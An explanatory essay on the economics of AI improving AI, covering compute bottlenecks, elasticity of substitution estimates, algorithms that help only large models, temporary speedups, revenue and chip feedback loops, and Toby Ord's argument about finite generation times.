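A million AI researchers would achieve little if they couldn't test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. Whether a fixed supply of it stops the loop of AI improving AI depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and computing contribute equally to research. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited thinking can only double research effort. If it is 2, a hundred times as much thinking raises research effort thirtyfold, and more thinking can raise it without limit.

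*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if the return to research is high enough.

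But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models a company plans to release. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of one experiment has risen faster than pay, even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

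The evidence can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took up 90 per cent of research computing and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were the same at every company and never changed. But a constant ratio also implies that companies could always run the same number of large experiments. This is a serious weakness in testing the second version, which is about that number.

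Researchers can already predict some results for large models from experiments on much smaller ones, and AI might help them improve these predictions. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on computing as mixed.

### Algorithms that only help large models

A better algorithm may need a large model to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that training methods had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depended on companies also using more computing.

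Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let T be the computing power used for training, and suppose that capabilities are

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. After that, they do nothing until the company gets more computing power. A loop that depends on software alone would stop there, however many AI researchers were working on it.

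They also give a reason to doubt that the limit is so strict. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, as university researchers often do today.

Data may be another limit. Synthetic data is much harder to check in biology than in programming, because checking it may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. The loop might therefore make AI much better at AI research without improving it as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

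### Temporary spurts

AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI makes only one of them more efficient. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by 45 per cent. If it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the total falls by 49.5 per cent. The total can never fall by more than half, because the other process still needs as much computing as before.

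At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the process that AI is improving raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once that process is a hundred times as efficient, another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.01 per cent. The loop could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI also learns to improve the other process.

Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, that share can at most double.

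METR measured this kind of slowdown in AI agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Paying people brought steadier gains, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. This is good evidence that agents can use up the easy improvements quickly, though it covers only one small model, and the curve of the agents' progress comes from a single run.

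### Revenue and investment

Better software can drive the loop, and so can more chips and data bought with revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues take their method for combining such loops from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (NBER Working Paper 35155), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek.

Several feedback loops can together make growth accelerate even if none could do so alone. Suppose that 1 per cent more software raises the yearly addition to software by 0.5 per cent and the yearly addition to chips by 0.6 per cent, while 1 per cent more chips raises the yearly addition to chips by 0.5 per cent and to software by 0.6 per cent. Neither stock's growth would accelerate by itself, because 0.5 is below 1. But when both stocks grow by 1 per cent, the yearly addition to each rises by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues generalise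 this to any number of stocks. They put the elasticities in a matrix with a row and a column for each stock, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1.1 in this example, is above 1.

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, software alone contributes 0.56, so the other loops need to contribute only 0.44 for the total to reach 1. For a company that buys training compute in proportion to its budget, they would contribute 0.44 if each extra point on Epoch's index raised the budget by about 7 per cent, even without counting the extra compute for experiments.

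Nobody has measured well how much improvements in models raise AI companies' revenue and budgets. Revenue has roughly tripled each year, but some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more people learned to use the existing ones. Investors also fund most of the companies' spending, based on what they expect AI to earn in future. If they lost confidence, budgets could shrink while models kept improving.

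Loops that involve chips are also slower than loops that involve only software. A company can start using a better model almost immediately, but building chip factories and data centres takes years. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing faster than the economy unless AI makes the economy grow faster too.

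### Acceleration without infinity

A feedback strength that stays at any fixed value above 1 leads to an infinite result in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can also accelerate forever without doing this. One example is

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises as A grows. Suppose k is 0.1 and A starts at 2.72, so it grows by 10 per cent a year at first. After 20 years, A is about 1,600 and growing by 74 per cent a year. After 30 years, it is over 500 million and growing by about 200 per cent a year, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

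Ord suggests that AI research could follow this rule if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from each other. Briscoe and colleagues proposed the same n log n formula for the value of a network. Ord considers his scenario a narrow possibility, since even slightly diminishing returns would lower the growth rate.

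He thinks a much more likely reason for growth to stay finite is generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Equations like those above treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to develop a model before the model can help with the next one. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

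Capabilities could reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the sum grows without limit, so a singularity is impossible.

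Suppose that each generation makes AI twice as capable and takes half as long to develop as the one before, but never less than a month. The first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, the growth rate stops rising and capabilities double every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. Eventually, AI would approach some other limit, such as the available chips or data, and capabilities would level off as in a logistic curve.

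There is probably a limit to how short each round of AI improving AI can get. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten a round by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient algorithms could make training faster. Some changes, such as rewriting an agent's instructions, take only seconds, but Ord expects these quick changes to soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same.

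### What a local measurement can tell

Ord argues that measuring the feedback strength over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach infinity. In his example, the feedback strength is 1.14 after 20 years, and an observer who assumed it would stay there would expect A to become infinite ten years later. After 30 years, the feedback strength is 1.05 and the growth rate is higher, and the same calculation again puts infinity ten years away, as it would in any other year.

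This is a strong objection to predicting when capabilities will become infinite, but it barely weakens the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Their condition concerns only acceleration, and they say it may hold at one moment and fail later. In Ord's example, a feedback strength of 1.14 correctly indicates that growth is accelerating.

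The objection applies more directly to Tadepalli's model, in which acceleration and infinite growth always occur together. This follows from the assumption that the elasticities never change.

These measurements can also lag when model generations are long. If a new model takes six months to develop, the effect of today's research on later research may not show up for half a year, and a measurement taken in between would miss it. Ord therefore suggests that companies report their generation times, and that researchers look at how the feedback strength is changing as well as its current value.

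Whether growth is heading for infinity matters little for many practical purposes. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, a decade of progress would take a year, and governments would have much less time to respond.
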